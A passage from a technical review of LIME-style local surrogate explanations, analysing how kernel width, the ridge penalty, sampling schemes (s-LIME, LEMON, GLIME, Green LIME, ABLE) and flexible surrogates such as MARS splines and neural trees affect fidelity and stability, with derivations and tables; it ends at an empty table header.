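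Two people are too few to show that the trade-off holds on real data, and the paper does not give curves for them as it does for the toy dataset. The method is also slow because it reruns LIME for every width it tries. The two searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. Stadler and colleagues use the same approach to set their kernel widths but call the repeated runs inefficient.

### Zero coefficients on the wine data

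Gaudel and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest trained on the wine dataset, with quartile binning switched off and four features per explanation. All four coefficients were zero at a kernel width of 0.1 but not at 0.75 or 100, and the features ranked differently at those two widths.

The researchers plotted R-squared against width for two wines. R-squared never exceeded about 0.6 for either wine, and it did not always change steadily with the width. For one of these wines, at a width of 0.1, nearly all the sample weight was on the wine itself.

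### How the coefficients collapse

The collapse is easiest to see with binary features. Suppose an instance has ten features, each switched off in half of the samples, and a sample's squared distance from the instance is the number of features switched off. A sample with m features off then has weight exp(−m/σ²).

1. At LIME's default width for ten features, 0.75 × √10 or about 2.37, a sample with one feature off has a weight of 0.84.
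2. At a width of 0.1, the same sample has a weight of e<sup>−100</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>.
3. Samples with every feature on still have a weight of 1. There are about five of these in 5,000, all identical to the instance, and they now carry almost all the weight.
4. Identical samples determine the surrogate's height but not its slopes.
5. LIME's regression adds a penalty for large coefficients. The slopes now have almost no effect on the weighted error, so the program minimises the total by setting them close to zero.

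The ridge formula for one feature shows the last step. With the feature and the black box's outputs measured from their weighted averages, the program minimises Σ w<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> − βx<sub>i</sub>)² + λβ². The solution is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i x_i^2 + \lambda} = \frac{S}{S+\lambda}\,\beta_{\text{LS}}, \qquad S = \sum_i w_i x_i^2.$$

Here β<sub>LS</sub> is the coefficient that least squares would give without the penalty. The penalty hardly matters when S is much larger than λ, but when S is much smaller, it keeps the coefficient close to zero whatever the black box does. In LIME, λ stays at 1 however small the weights become. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that LIME uses this value only because it is the default in scikit-learn, the library that LIME uses for the regression.

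A narrow kernel also reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is n if all n weights are equal and close to 1 if one sample has nearly all the weight. The table shows the results of both formulas for 5,000 samples of the ten features. The black box is exactly linear, with a slope of 1 for every feature.

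| Kernel width | Weight with one feature off | Effective sample size | Weight on copies of the instance | LIME's coefficient | Weighted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 | 0.84 | 4,620 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 720 | 4% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 7 | 83% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 5 | nearly 100% | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup> | 5 | nearly 100% | 0 | 0 |

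A linear surrogate could match this black box perfectly at any width, so the poor fit at small widths comes entirely from the procedure. The effective sample size makes the last two rows look better than they are, because the five effective samples are all copies of the instance.

The same thing happens in the wine experiment, which used continuous features rather than ones and zeros. If the 13 features are standardised and independent, even the nearest of 5,000 samples typically has a squared distance of about 2 from an average wine. At a width of 0.1, that sample's weight is about e<sup>−200</sup>.

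OptiLIME's toy dataset has only one feature, so it avoids this problem. For an average instance and a width of 0.1, 5,000 samples of one standardised feature have an effective sample size of about 500. Even at a width of 0.5, the effective size falls from 2,290 with one feature to 100 with five and about two with ten. Widths that are harmless for the toy dataset can therefore leave almost no usable samples for wine.

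### Removing the penalty or adding samples

Visani and colleagues recommend dropping LIME's ridge penalty. The penalty is useful when data are noisy, but LIME's data contain no noise because every output comes directly from the black box. In their example, the penalty badly distorts the surrogate at small kernel widths.

Without the penalty, the coefficients of a surrogate fitted to ones and zeros do not shrink to zero as the kernel narrows. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) argues that each coefficient instead approaches the change in the black box's output when that feature alone is switched off. Samples with one feature off have tiny weights, but those with two off have far smaller ones, so the samples with one feature off determine the coefficients. The paper supports this with numerical checks rather than a proof.

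Those checks use every possible combination of features, whereas LIME draws combinations at random. With 20 features, only about one draw in 50,000 has at most one feature switched off, so LIME usually gets none. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that removing the penalty made image explanations only slightly more stable at small widths, because too few samples had a usable weight.

More samples would also help. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, for a linear black box and samples centred on the instance, the penalty's effect disappears as the number of samples grows. But at the width of 0.25 in the table above, the program would need about 9 billion samples to bring the coefficient up to half its correct value.

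A kernel width means little without the distance used with it. OptiLIME divides the squared distance by the width rather than by its square, so its 0.3 corresponds to a σ of about 0.55. LIME's software takes the square root of the weights used here, which turns e<sup>−100</sup> into e<sup>−50</sup>. For an image with half of its 20 patches switched off, Tan and colleagues' formula gives a weight of about 10<sup>−70</sup> at the default setting of 0.25. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* describes a default distance based on the share of patches still present, with 0.25 as the value of σ², which gives a weight of 0.71 for the same image. The default is therefore narrow enough under the first formula for the coefficients to collapse, but so wide under the second that the weights hardly matter.

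### Low error without a useful explanation

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured LIME's error at six kernel widths on five real datasets. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a neural network on each dataset and compared probabilities on 50,000 new samples around each instance. The table gives LIME's root mean squared error for four of the 15 combinations of dataset and model.

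| Dataset and black box | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | Default | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, neural network | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.219 | 0.262 | 0.499 | 0.811 |
| Wine, random forest | 0.041 | 0.118 | 0.185 | 0.156 | 0.376 | 0.545 |
| Liver disease, random forest | 0.209 | 0.257 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.187 | 0.348 |
| Liver disease, naive Bayes | 0.047 | 0.449 | 0.296 | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.023 |

The error was lowest at a width of 0.1 in 13 of the 15 combinations, which seems to contradict Gaudel and colleagues' result for wine. However, low errors at 0.1 do not show that LIME found the right slopes, because a surrogate whose coefficients are all zero can also have a low error in a small neighbourhood. Suppose a model's output changes by 0.1 per unit of each of 13 features. If the test samples vary by 0.1 in each feature, a constant surrogate has a typical error of 0.036. Its R-squared would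 be zero, because it reproduces none of the variation in the model's output.

Much of the error in the last column may come from extrapolation rather than from the black box's curvature within the range of the data. The test samples spread out as the width grows, but LIME draws its samples from the same distribution at every width. If the features are standardised, a typical test sample at a width of 4 lies far beyond nearly all the samples used to fit the surrogate.

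R-squared can also rise with the kernel width. *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (2024) reports that, for networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, widening the kernel from 0.1 to 0.7 generally improved the weighted R-squared. The ten-feature table shows the same pattern for a linear model, so such a rise does not necessarily mean that the black box is simpler over a larger region.

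### Sampling at the chosen scale

Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, draws samples at the chosen scale instead of drawing them widely and then giving distant ones less weight. For tabular data, it adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each feature of the instance. For an image, it dims each patch by a random amount of up to σ, so a patch can be slightly dimmed as well as fully on or off. All samples then have equal weight. The method needs inputs that can vary continuously, so it does not work for text.

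To see what the coefficients measure, take one feature and write each sample as x + σu, where u is standard normal noise. By Taylor's theorem,

$$f(x+\sigma u) = f(x) + \sigma u\,f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2u^2 f''(x) + \tfrac{1}{6}\sigma^3u^3 f'''(x) + \dots$$

The regression slope is the covariance of the inputs and outputs divided by the variance of the inputs, σ². The second-derivative term does not contribute to the covariance, because u³ averages to zero, so

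$$\text{slope} = f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 f'''(x) + \dots$$

As σ shrinks, the surrogate's slope approaches the black box's slope at the instance. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0.5, the correct slope is 0.75. Local sampling gives 3.75 at σ = 1 and 0.78 at σ = 0.1. With several features, the surrogate's coefficients approach the black box's gradient, as long as the surrogate keeps all the features.

Gaudel and colleagues compared s-LIME with LIME on tabular data, images and time series. For each method, they chose the kernel width that gave the best average R-squared.

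| Data | Black box | s-LIME's R-squared | LIME's R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Compas | Small neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Compas | Random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes | Small neural network | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Diabetes | Random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| StarlightCurves (time series) | ResNet, a deep network | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| StarlightCurves | Decision tree | 0.25 | 0.19 |
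| MNIST (handwritten digits) | VGG16, a deep network | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The improvement is large for most smooth models, though not for VGG16 on MNIST. But each R-squared appears to be measured within the method's own neighbourhood, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 may partly reflect a smaller region that is easier to fit.

Recall is a fairer comparison, because both methods have to find the same features. On Compas, s-LIME recovered all the features that a logistic regression used, while LIME recovered 52% on average. The theory predicts perfect recall here. A logistic regression's slope for a feature is p(1 − p) times the feature's weight, where p is the predicted probability, so only the features it uses have non-zero slopes. For a decision tree on the same data, the two methods had almost equal recall (66% and 65%).

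### Models with flat regions

On decision trees and random forests, s-LIME can fail at small widths for a different reason. These models are piecewise constant, so their slope is zero almost everywhere, and s-LIME correctly returns zero. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is not very useful and suggest a larger width or a rule-based surrogate.

A larger width gives a non-zero coefficient, but its size depends on the width. Suppose the bank's model outputs 1 if standardised income exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise, and an applicant is half a standard deviation below it. Local sampling gives these coefficients for income:

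| Sampling width | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.00001 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

With 5,000 samples at a width of 0.1, the program would almost certainly find no one above the cut-off and report exactly zero. The other values are correct for their own neighbourhoods, and more samples would not bring them closer together. *Regional Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about tabular data, where categories often create jumps and the meaning of a linear approximation is unclear. In its experiment with a random forest trained on German credit records, LIME's coefficients for the same applicants changed with the kernel width.

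Even for a smooth model, one width may not suit every instance. For three instances from the StarlightCurves data, s-LIME's R-squared for the ResNet peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a logistic regression on the same data, the same widths were best for all the instances. Both models were explained using the same sampling method, so the difference must come from the models.

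Gaudel and colleagues also found that the widths with the highest R-squared produced the explanations that best matched the features a model was known to use. They therefore recommend R-squared as a guide for choosing the width when those features are unknown. But they could check this only on readable models, and *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is still no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data.

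### BayLIME's test of sensitivity to the width

Another approach is to make the explanation depend less on the width. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, do this by combining LIME's estimate with a prior estimate of the coefficients. With one standardised feature and the same weight w for all n samples, the result is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\beta_{\text{LS}}.$$

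μ₀ is the prior estimate, λ is the confidence in it, and α is the precision of the new samples. With μ₀ = 0 and α = 1, this is the ridge formula. LIME's penalty therefore works like a prior belief that every coefficient is zero, and a narrow kernel shrinks w, which gives that prior more influence.

Zhao and colleagues call αwn the number of effective samples. Unlike the effective sample size defined earlier, it halves when every weight is halved. αwn is the quantity that determines how much the prior or the penalty matters.

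To test sensitivity, they chose a plausible range of kernel widths and drew 5,000 random pairs from it. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference between the widths:

$$R = \text{median}\left(\frac{\lVert h(l_1) - h(l_2)\rVert}{|l_1 - l_2|}\right)$$

The vector h(l) contains the coefficients at width l, and a lower R means less sensitivity. The researchers used a fixed, large number of samples (such as 1,000) to limit the effect of random variation. LIME and a version of BayLIME with no prior information had similar sensitivity. BayLIME versions with an informative prior were clearly less sensitive.

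This result follows largely from the formula, because the prior does not change with the width. An explanation that ignored the black box completely would get a perfect score of zero. So would LIME over a range of widths where all its coefficients have shrunk to zero. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

In this test, the prior was the average of earlier LIME explanations for similar instances. Those explanations also needed a kernel width, so BayLIME moves part of the choice of width to an earlier step. It also makes the explanation less local, because each coefficient now partly describes other people.

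### What comes from the procedure and what comes from the model

Zero coefficients for a smooth model come from the explanation procedure. In the ten-feature example, they appear even though the black box is linear, and sampling near the instance prevents them. A random forest can also produce zeros itself, because its output is flat around the instance. Both causes may apply in the wine experiment. The weights alone were enough to produce zeros, but the black box was a random forest, so s-LIME could also have returned zeros at a small enough width.

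R-squared falls at large widths because the surrogate is too simple for the model's shape. OptiLIME's polynomial is curved, so a straight line cannot fit it well over a wide range, however the program draws its samples.

Much of the instability at small widths also comes from the procedure. LIME's outputs contain no noise, so they scatter around the surrogate only because the black box is curved, and this scatter shrinks faster than the spread of the inputs. For f(x) = x² and 5,000 samples drawn around the instance, the standard deviation of the slope between runs falls from 0.045 at σ = 1 to 0.0045 at σ = 0.1. Visani and colleagues expected unstable coefficients at small widths because a slope is harder to estimate when the inputs lie close together, a difficulty that arises when the outputs contain a fixed amount of noise.

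Reweighting distant samples removes this advantage when there are many features. With d features, the number of samples near the instance falls roughly in proportion to σ<sup>d</sup>, so the slope's standard deviation is proportional to σ<sup>1−d/2</sup>. As the kernel narrows, the slope becomes steadier with one feature, stays about as steady with two, and becomes less steady with three or more.

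In OptiLIME's one-feature example, the stability index fell at small widths, although by this calculation the coefficients should have become steadier. The index measures differences between runs relative to each coefficient's estimated error, so it may have fallen because the estimated errors shrank faster than the differences. Gaudel and colleagues left the stability of s-LIME for future work, so their experiments do not settle the question.

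If the black box is smooth and the program samples locally, a narrow neighbourhood can therefore give both a close fit and stable coefficients. The slope at the applicant's exact income shows what a few extra dollars would do, but she may still need a wider neighbourhood. If she is considering a job that pays 5,000 dollars more, the neighbourhood should include incomes that high, even if the line then fits less well.

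## Comparisons of sampling schemes and surrogate types

Many of LIME's failures depend on where it draws its samples and what kind of simple model it fits to them, both of which a designer can change. Researchers have proposed replacements for both, and usually report higher fidelity than LIME. A fair comparison requires scoring every method on the same inputs and choosing each method's kernel width with equal care, which several of these studies don't do.

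### LEMON: drawing samples around the instance

LEMON, a method from 2023, draws its samples from the neighbourhood itself. Shrestha and colleagues, who use it as a baseline and as part of their own method, describe the procedure for n features:

1. Draw a random direction by drawing n standard normal numbers and dividing them by the length of the resulting vector.
2. Draw a distance r from the distribution F below.
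3. Move that far from the instance in that direction, and record the black box's output.

$$F(r) = \frac{\int_0^r K(s)\,s^{n-1}\,ds}{\int_0^{r_{\max}} K(s)\,s^{n-1}\,ds}$$

K(s) is the kernel weight at distance s, and F(r) is the share of samples that fall within distance r. The factor s<sup>n−1</sup> accounts for the growth of a sphere's surface area with its radius. With 13 features, doubling the radius multiplies the surface area by 4,096. The cut-off r<sub>max</sub> keeps 99.9% of the distribution.

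With LIME's Gaussian kernel, LEMON's sampling amounts to adding normally distributed noise to the instance and leaving out the most distant draws. For tabular data, LEMON is therefore almost the same as s-LIME, and both avoid losing usable samples when the kernel is narrow.

Shrestha and colleagues tested six kernel widths on each of their 15 combinations of dataset and black box. They report that LEMON's root mean squared error was 47% lower than LIME's on average. Averaging their published errors at each width shows where the gain comes from:

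| Kernel width | LIME's average error | LEMON's average error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.091 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.132 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.172 | 26% |
| LIME's default | 0.422 | 0.174 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.564 | 0.192 | 66% |

The test points came from the same distribution that LEMON samples. LIME's weighted samples follow a different distribution, closer to the average of the data. At a width of 0.1 the two distributions are almost the same, so LEMON's lower error there is good evidence for direct sampling. At the two widest settings, much of LEMON's gain comes from training on the kind of input used in the test, which LIME didn't do.

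Those inputs are also unlike the data. In a dataset with n standardised features, two randomly chosen rows are typically √(2n) apart, while LEMON's samples typically lie σ√n from the instance. When σ exceeds 1.41, a sampled applicant is therefore usually farther from the original applicant than another real applicant would be. LIME's default width is between 2.25 and 4.24 for these five datasets, so a third of the comparisons mostly concern inputs of this kind.

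For a naive Bayes classifier of breast cancer data at the default width, LEMON's error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.513. The classifier probably returns almost the same probability for nearly all inputs sampled so far from the patient's data, so a flat surrogate fits them well without explaining the patient's prediction. Over the four widths up to 1, LEMON's average error was 38% lower than LIME's, which is a better measure of its benefit.

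### GLIME and the distance of LIME's image samples

LIME cannot sample close to an image, because it can only switch whole patches on or off. Its kernel can give distant samples less weight but can't bring them closer. Tan and colleagues measured how far LIME's samples lie from the original on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The distance was about 0.7 times the length of the original image's vector of pixel values. Blanking half the patches to black removes half of the squared length on average, so the expected ratio is about √0.5, or 0.71.

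GLIME, their framework, includes two quite different remedies. GLIME-Binomial still switches patches on and off but keeps each one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}},$$

which builds the kernel into the sampling. It has the same target coefficients as LIME and should reach them with fewer samples. GLIME-Gauss adds normal noise to the instance instead. This changes the neighbourhood and therefore the target, so an explanation from GLIME-Gauss can differ from LIME's even with unlimited samples.

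Tan and colleagues explained the predictions of two image networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer, for 100 images from different ImageNet classes. They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches that two lists share by the number that appear in either. At the default width of 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples, which means two runs shared about 11 of their 20 patches. Both versions of GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples.

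The result for GLIME-Binomial at this width is hard to reconcile with its formula. At σ = 0.25, the program would drop a patch about once in nine million draws. With 2,048 samples of an image that has 50 patches, the chance that any patch is missing is only about 1%. The regression would almost certainly be fitting only copies of the original, and the runs could agree perfectly yet contain no information about the model. Tan and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.99 for one image at this width, which identical samples could not produce, so their software may scale the width differently. The objection doesn't apply at wider settings, where GLIME-Binomial also needed fewer samples than LIME for similar stability.

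The GLIME paper proves how many samples are enough for each method to come close to its target. For d patches, this number grows with d<sup>9</sup>2<sup>8d</sup>e<sup>8/σ²</sup> for LIME and with d<sup>5</sup>e<sup>4/σ²</sup> for GLIME-Binomial. The paper concludes that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster, but both numbers are upper limits on the samples needed, so their ratio does not measure the speed-up. At σ = 0.25, the factor e<sup>4/σ²</sup> alone is about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>, so neither theorem gives a useful guarantee in practice, and the stability experiments are better evidence for comparing the two methods.

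GLIME also had a higher R-squared than LIME, whose score was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. LIME's software computes this score on LIME's own weighted samples, so the score measures fit on heavily blanked images, while a score for GLIME-Gauss measures fit on slightly noisy ones. Tan and colleagues measured fidelity at fixed distances from the image only to compare versions of GLIME with each other. In that comparison, fidelity peaked at distances larger than σ, as expected, since noise of width σ in each of d features moves an input by about σ√d in total.

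The GLIME paper also reports two tests, each with ten participants, who rated explanations from 1 to 5. When the network was right, participants rated how well an explanation matched their own understanding, and GLIME averaged 3.37 to LIME's 2.96. When the network was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME averaged 3.42 to LIME's 2.33. Participants preferred GLIME's explanations on average, but people can find an explanation convincing even when it does not match the model.

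### Green LIME: choosing a few samples carefully

Random sampling is wasteful when each query to the black box takes a lot of resources. Green LIME, by Stadler and colleagues, uses optimal experimental design to choose its samples. It searches for the set of points that makes the joint uncertainty in the coefficients as small as possible, by minimising the determinant of the matrix of their expected squared errors.

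With one feature, the best design has two points at equal distances a on either side of the instance x. The surrogate's slope is then essentially

$$\frac{f(x+a) - f(x-a)}{2a}.$$

The program uses the remaining queries on slightly shifted copies of the two points, and it adds the instance itself. Repeating a query would add no information, because the black box always returns the same output for the same input.

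Stadler and colleagues compared Green LIME with LIME on the one-feature polynomial from *OptiLIME*. They explained 11 evenly spaced points, with 100 runs per point and only ten samples per run. Both methods used the kernel widths that OptiLIME had chosen by running LIME, so the tuning did not favour Green LIME. Green LIME's average error was between 0.02% and 21% lower than LIME's at ten of the points, and 35% higher at the right-hand edge.

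Those errors are hard to interpret. The measure is supposed to be a weighted average of the squared error near each point, and the curve behind the polynomial stays roughly between 5 and 18, but the reported values run from about 16,000 to 244,000. At x = 5, where the kernel width was 0.01, the weighted error should be close to zero, yet both methods score about 34,170. The values look like unweighted sums over a grid of 1,001 points across the whole range. If so, they measure the error far from the point being explained, where neither line was meant to fit.

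The study's other measure, the correlation between the surrogate's and the black box's outputs, can be used to estimate how often the surrogate's slope had the wrong sign. With one feature, all upward-sloping lines have the same correlation with the black box, and all downward-sloping lines have the opposite one, so each run with the wrong sign lowers the average. At x = 0, the averages were 0.998 for Green LIME and 0.739 for LIME. If Green LIME always had the right sign, LIME had the wrong one in 13 of its 100 runs. By the same calculation, LIME had the wrong sign in about 30 runs at x = 5 and in ten at x = 8.

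A user limited to ten queries therefore has good reason to choose the points carefully. The experiment had no baseline that draws ten random samples close to the instance, so it does not show how much optimal design adds to local sampling. The design also needs more points when there are more features, a case Stadler and colleagues did not test.

### ABLE: bracketing the decision boundary

The method of Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, draws its samples from the decision boundary, as Local Surrogate does. It finds them with adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that search for a small change to an input that makes the black box change its label. For the bank's refused applicant, it would work as follows:

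1. Create 150 slightly altered copies of her application.
2. Change each copy just enough for the black box to accept it.
3. Change each accepted version just enough for the black box to refuse it again.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the 300 accepted and refused versions.

The two versions in each pair lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides of it. Three of the four attacks tested need the black box's gradients, so ABLE does not work with every model when it uses them. The fourth, HopSkipJump, needs only the black box's outputs.

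Khadka and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on each of six tabular datasets and explained 100 predictions per dataset. They compared ABLE with LIME and three of its variants, GLIME, US-LIME and CALIME. US-LIME favours samples for which the black box's prediction is uncertain, and CALIME generates samples that respect estimated causal relations between features.

| Method | Average R-squared |
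|---|---|
| ABLE with the best gradient-based attack | 0.906 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.831 |
| CALIME | 0.612 |
| US-LIME | 0.516 |
| LIME | 0.502 |
| GLIME | 0.502 |

At least one version of ABLE had the highest score in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. The largest gap was for a plain network trained on the Covertype data, where ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME 0.026.

However, the study tested each method in its own neighbourhood. ABLE's altered copies lie within 0.2 standardised units of the instance, while the baselines' test samples came from their own sampling procedures, which were usually much wider. Most smooth networks are nearly linear within a distance of 0.2, so an ordinary regression on the 150 copies, which the study does not include, might have scored just as well.

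The high scores are also surprising if the test points surround the instance. Suppose an applicant's probability of repayment is 0.95 and varies between 0.94 and 0.96 among her altered copies. A logistic regression fitted to labels at the boundary might predict 0.99 for all of them, which looks close but gives an R-squared of about −48. An average of 0.906 would be easier to explain if the test points were pairs near the boundary, which the description of the test does not rule out.

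Khadka and colleagues chose ABLE's radius and number of copies by comparing 20 settings on the same datasets and networks, and they report no such search for the baselines. This uneven tuning probably matters less than the difference in neighbourhoods, because ABLE's average varied only between 0.827 and 0.908 across the settings.

Some of the boundary points do not describe possible inputs. All 22 features of the Mushroom dataset, such as colour and odour, are categorical, and the researchers converted them to numbers. An attack that changes these numbers by small amounts can stop at a value between two categories that corresponds to neither.

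The identical averages for LIME and GLIME suggest that GLIME's advantage on images may not carry over to tabular data. This may be because LIME's default kernel for tables is so wide that the weights have little effect.

### Why a more flexible surrogate fits a wider neighbourhood

All these methods still fit a straight line or a straight boundary, and better sampling cannot make a straight line follow a curve. A surrogate that can bend does not have this limit. For f(x) = x² on an interval of half-width h, the best straight line has a mean squared error of 4h⁴/45. If we divide the interval into k equal parts and fit a line to each, every line covers a half-width of only h/k, so the error falls to

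$$\frac{4}{45}\left(\frac{h}{k}\right)^4.$$

The lines meet where the parts join, so they form one continuous surrogate with k − 1 bends. It covers an interval k times as wide as a single line does, with the same error.

Over the whole range from −1 to 1, the best two-piece surrogate is g(x) = |x| − 1/6. Its R-squared is 0.94, compared with 0 for the best straight line, and its slope at x = 0.5 is 1, the same as the curve's. A single bend therefore almost removes the conflict between local and global fidelity for this curve.

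The two-piece surrogate's score of 0.94 measures the fit of the whole surrogate, so it only helps a reader who sees both pieces. If the software displays only the slope at x = 0.5, the reader learns that the output rises by 1 per unit of x. Any straight line with that slope has an R-squared of −3.75 or worse over the whole range.

### Splines in place of straight lines

HF-LIME, the new method in Shrestha and colleagues' study, combines LEMON's sampling with a nonlinear surrogate called MARS, which is built from hinge functions such as (x − t)<sub>+</sub> and (t − x)<sub>+</sub>. The first equals x − t when x is above the knot t and zero otherwise, and the second is its mirror image. The algorithm chooses the knots from the sampled values and can multiply hinges for different features to represent interactions.

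On average, HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's and 65% lower than LIME's. The comparison with LEMON is one of the cleanest in this literature because the two methods use the same sampling, widths and test distribution, and differ only in the surrogate. Some improvement was almost certain, since hinge functions can also represent a straight line, so the size of the gain is more informative than the fact that there was one.

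The gain depended heavily on the black box. The published errors, averaged over all datasets and widths, were 44% lower than LEMON's for random forests, 29% lower for naive Bayes and 17% lower for neural networks. This is probably because forests and hinge functions both split on one feature at a time, whereas a network's output can bend in directions that mix many features.

For the random forest trained on the wine data, the linear surrogate had an error of 0.051 at a width of 0.3, and the spline had the same error at a width of 1, so the spline covered a neighbourhood more than three times as wide. For the neural network trained on the credit data, the errors at a width of 0.5 were 0.152 for the linear surrogate and 0.140 for the spline, so the spline could cover only a slightly wider neighbourhood at the same accuracy.

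For x², adding pieces to the spline reduces the error by the same factor at any width. But in the experiments, the average reduction fell from 45% at a width of 0.1 to 28% at a width of 1 and about 20% at the two widest settings, probably because the black boxes have more bends and interactions over wide areas than the spline can represent.

HF-LIME had a higher error than LEMON in two of the 90 comparisons, although Shrestha and colleagues write that it had the lowest error throughout. The larger gap was for a neural network trained on the breast cancer data, where HF-LIME's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228. This dataset has 32 features, so a flexible surrogate had more to estimate on it than on any of the others.

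Shrestha and colleagues say that MARS is about as easy to interpret as a linear regression, but they do not report how many terms their explanations had or test them on readers. Their way of summarising the surrogate can also mislead. They take each hinge function's coefficient as its contribution and combine those for the same feature. Recall Kopper's function that rises with a slope of 5 up to x = 5 and is flat afterwards. A spline can reproduce this exactly as

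$$g(x) = 25 - 5\,(5 - x)_+.$$

Increasing x raises the output below the knot and has no effect above it. But the only coefficient is −5, so a reader would conclude that increasing x lowers the output. To prevent this mistake, the software would have to report the surrogate's slope at the instance or show the reader the knot.

The study also describes HF-LIME as more stable than the other methods, meaning that its error varies less between instances, not that repeated runs give the same coefficients. How the extra flexibility affects stability across runs therefore remains an open question.

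### Neural decision trees

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured that drawback with a different surrogate. Their program fits an ordinary decision tree to LIME's samples and converts it into a small neural network, with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. It then replaces every yes-or-no split with a gradual one and adjusts all the splits together to match the black box more closely.

They compared this neural tree with a linear surrogate and an ordinary tree on eight tabular datasets. The black box was always a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives fidelity as R-squared, and stability as the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, which is 1 if the relative importance of the features is the same in every run.

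| Dataset | Linear: fidelity | Tree: fidelity | Neural tree: fidelity | Linear: stability | Neural tree: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
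| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted best on seven datasets, but the linear surrogate was clearly better on Ames Housing. A tree is a poor approximation to a model that adds up small effects of many features. If the output is the sum of ten features, each spread evenly over the same range, splitting once in the middle of a feature captures three quarters of that feature's variation. A tree five levels deep can split once on each of five features, giving 32 leaves and an R-squared of about 0.38. Splitting once on all ten features takes 1,024 leaves and raises the R-squared to 0.75, while a linear surrogate fits the model exactly with ten weights and an intercept.

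The neural tree was less stable than the linear surrogate on every dataset, especially Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help a user who ran the program many times and kept the best result, but an applicant who receives only one explanation cannot tell whether it is a good one.

The definition of the fidelity score does not specify whether the surrogates were scored on new perturbed samples. If they were scored on the same samples used to fit them, overfitting would have given the more flexible surrogates an advantage.

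Gradual splits also make the tree harder to read. In an ordinary tree, an applicant can follow a single path to the leaf that determines her result. In the neural tree, an input 0.1 past a threshold initially gives a signal of about 0.1 instead of 1, so many leaves contribute to the output and a single path explains only part of the prediction. The stability score compares lists of feature importances. A reader who sees only such a list gets the same form of explanation that LIME gives, without the structure that made the surrogate fit better.

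### How many samples flexibility needs

A program needs at least as many informative samples as there are numbers to estimate, even though the black box's outputs contain no noise. The count rises quickly with flexibility:

| Surrogate | 4 features | 13 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 14 | 33 |
| One bend per feature | 9 | 27 | 65 |
| The same, with all interactions between pairs | 33 | 339 | 2,049 |
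| Tree that splits once on every feature along each path | 16 | 8,192 | 4.3 billion |

The second and third rows do not include the positions of the bends. In practice, MARS and tree algorithms keep only the terms or splits that seem most useful, so they estimate far fewer numbers. But they choose those terms or splits using the same random samples, and a different sample can lead to different knots or splits. This is one way flexibility can make an explanation less stable.

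With the bank's four features and 5,000 samples, any of these surrogates would take little compute to fit. The applicant's ability to understand the result limits the choice of surrogate more than compute does. She can understand five numbers, but probably not 33, some of them for products of hinge functions.

### Neighbourhoods, widths and global fidelity

The studies differ most in where they scored the surrogates.

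| Study | What it varied | Black boxes and data | Inputs used for scoring | Treatment of kernel width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
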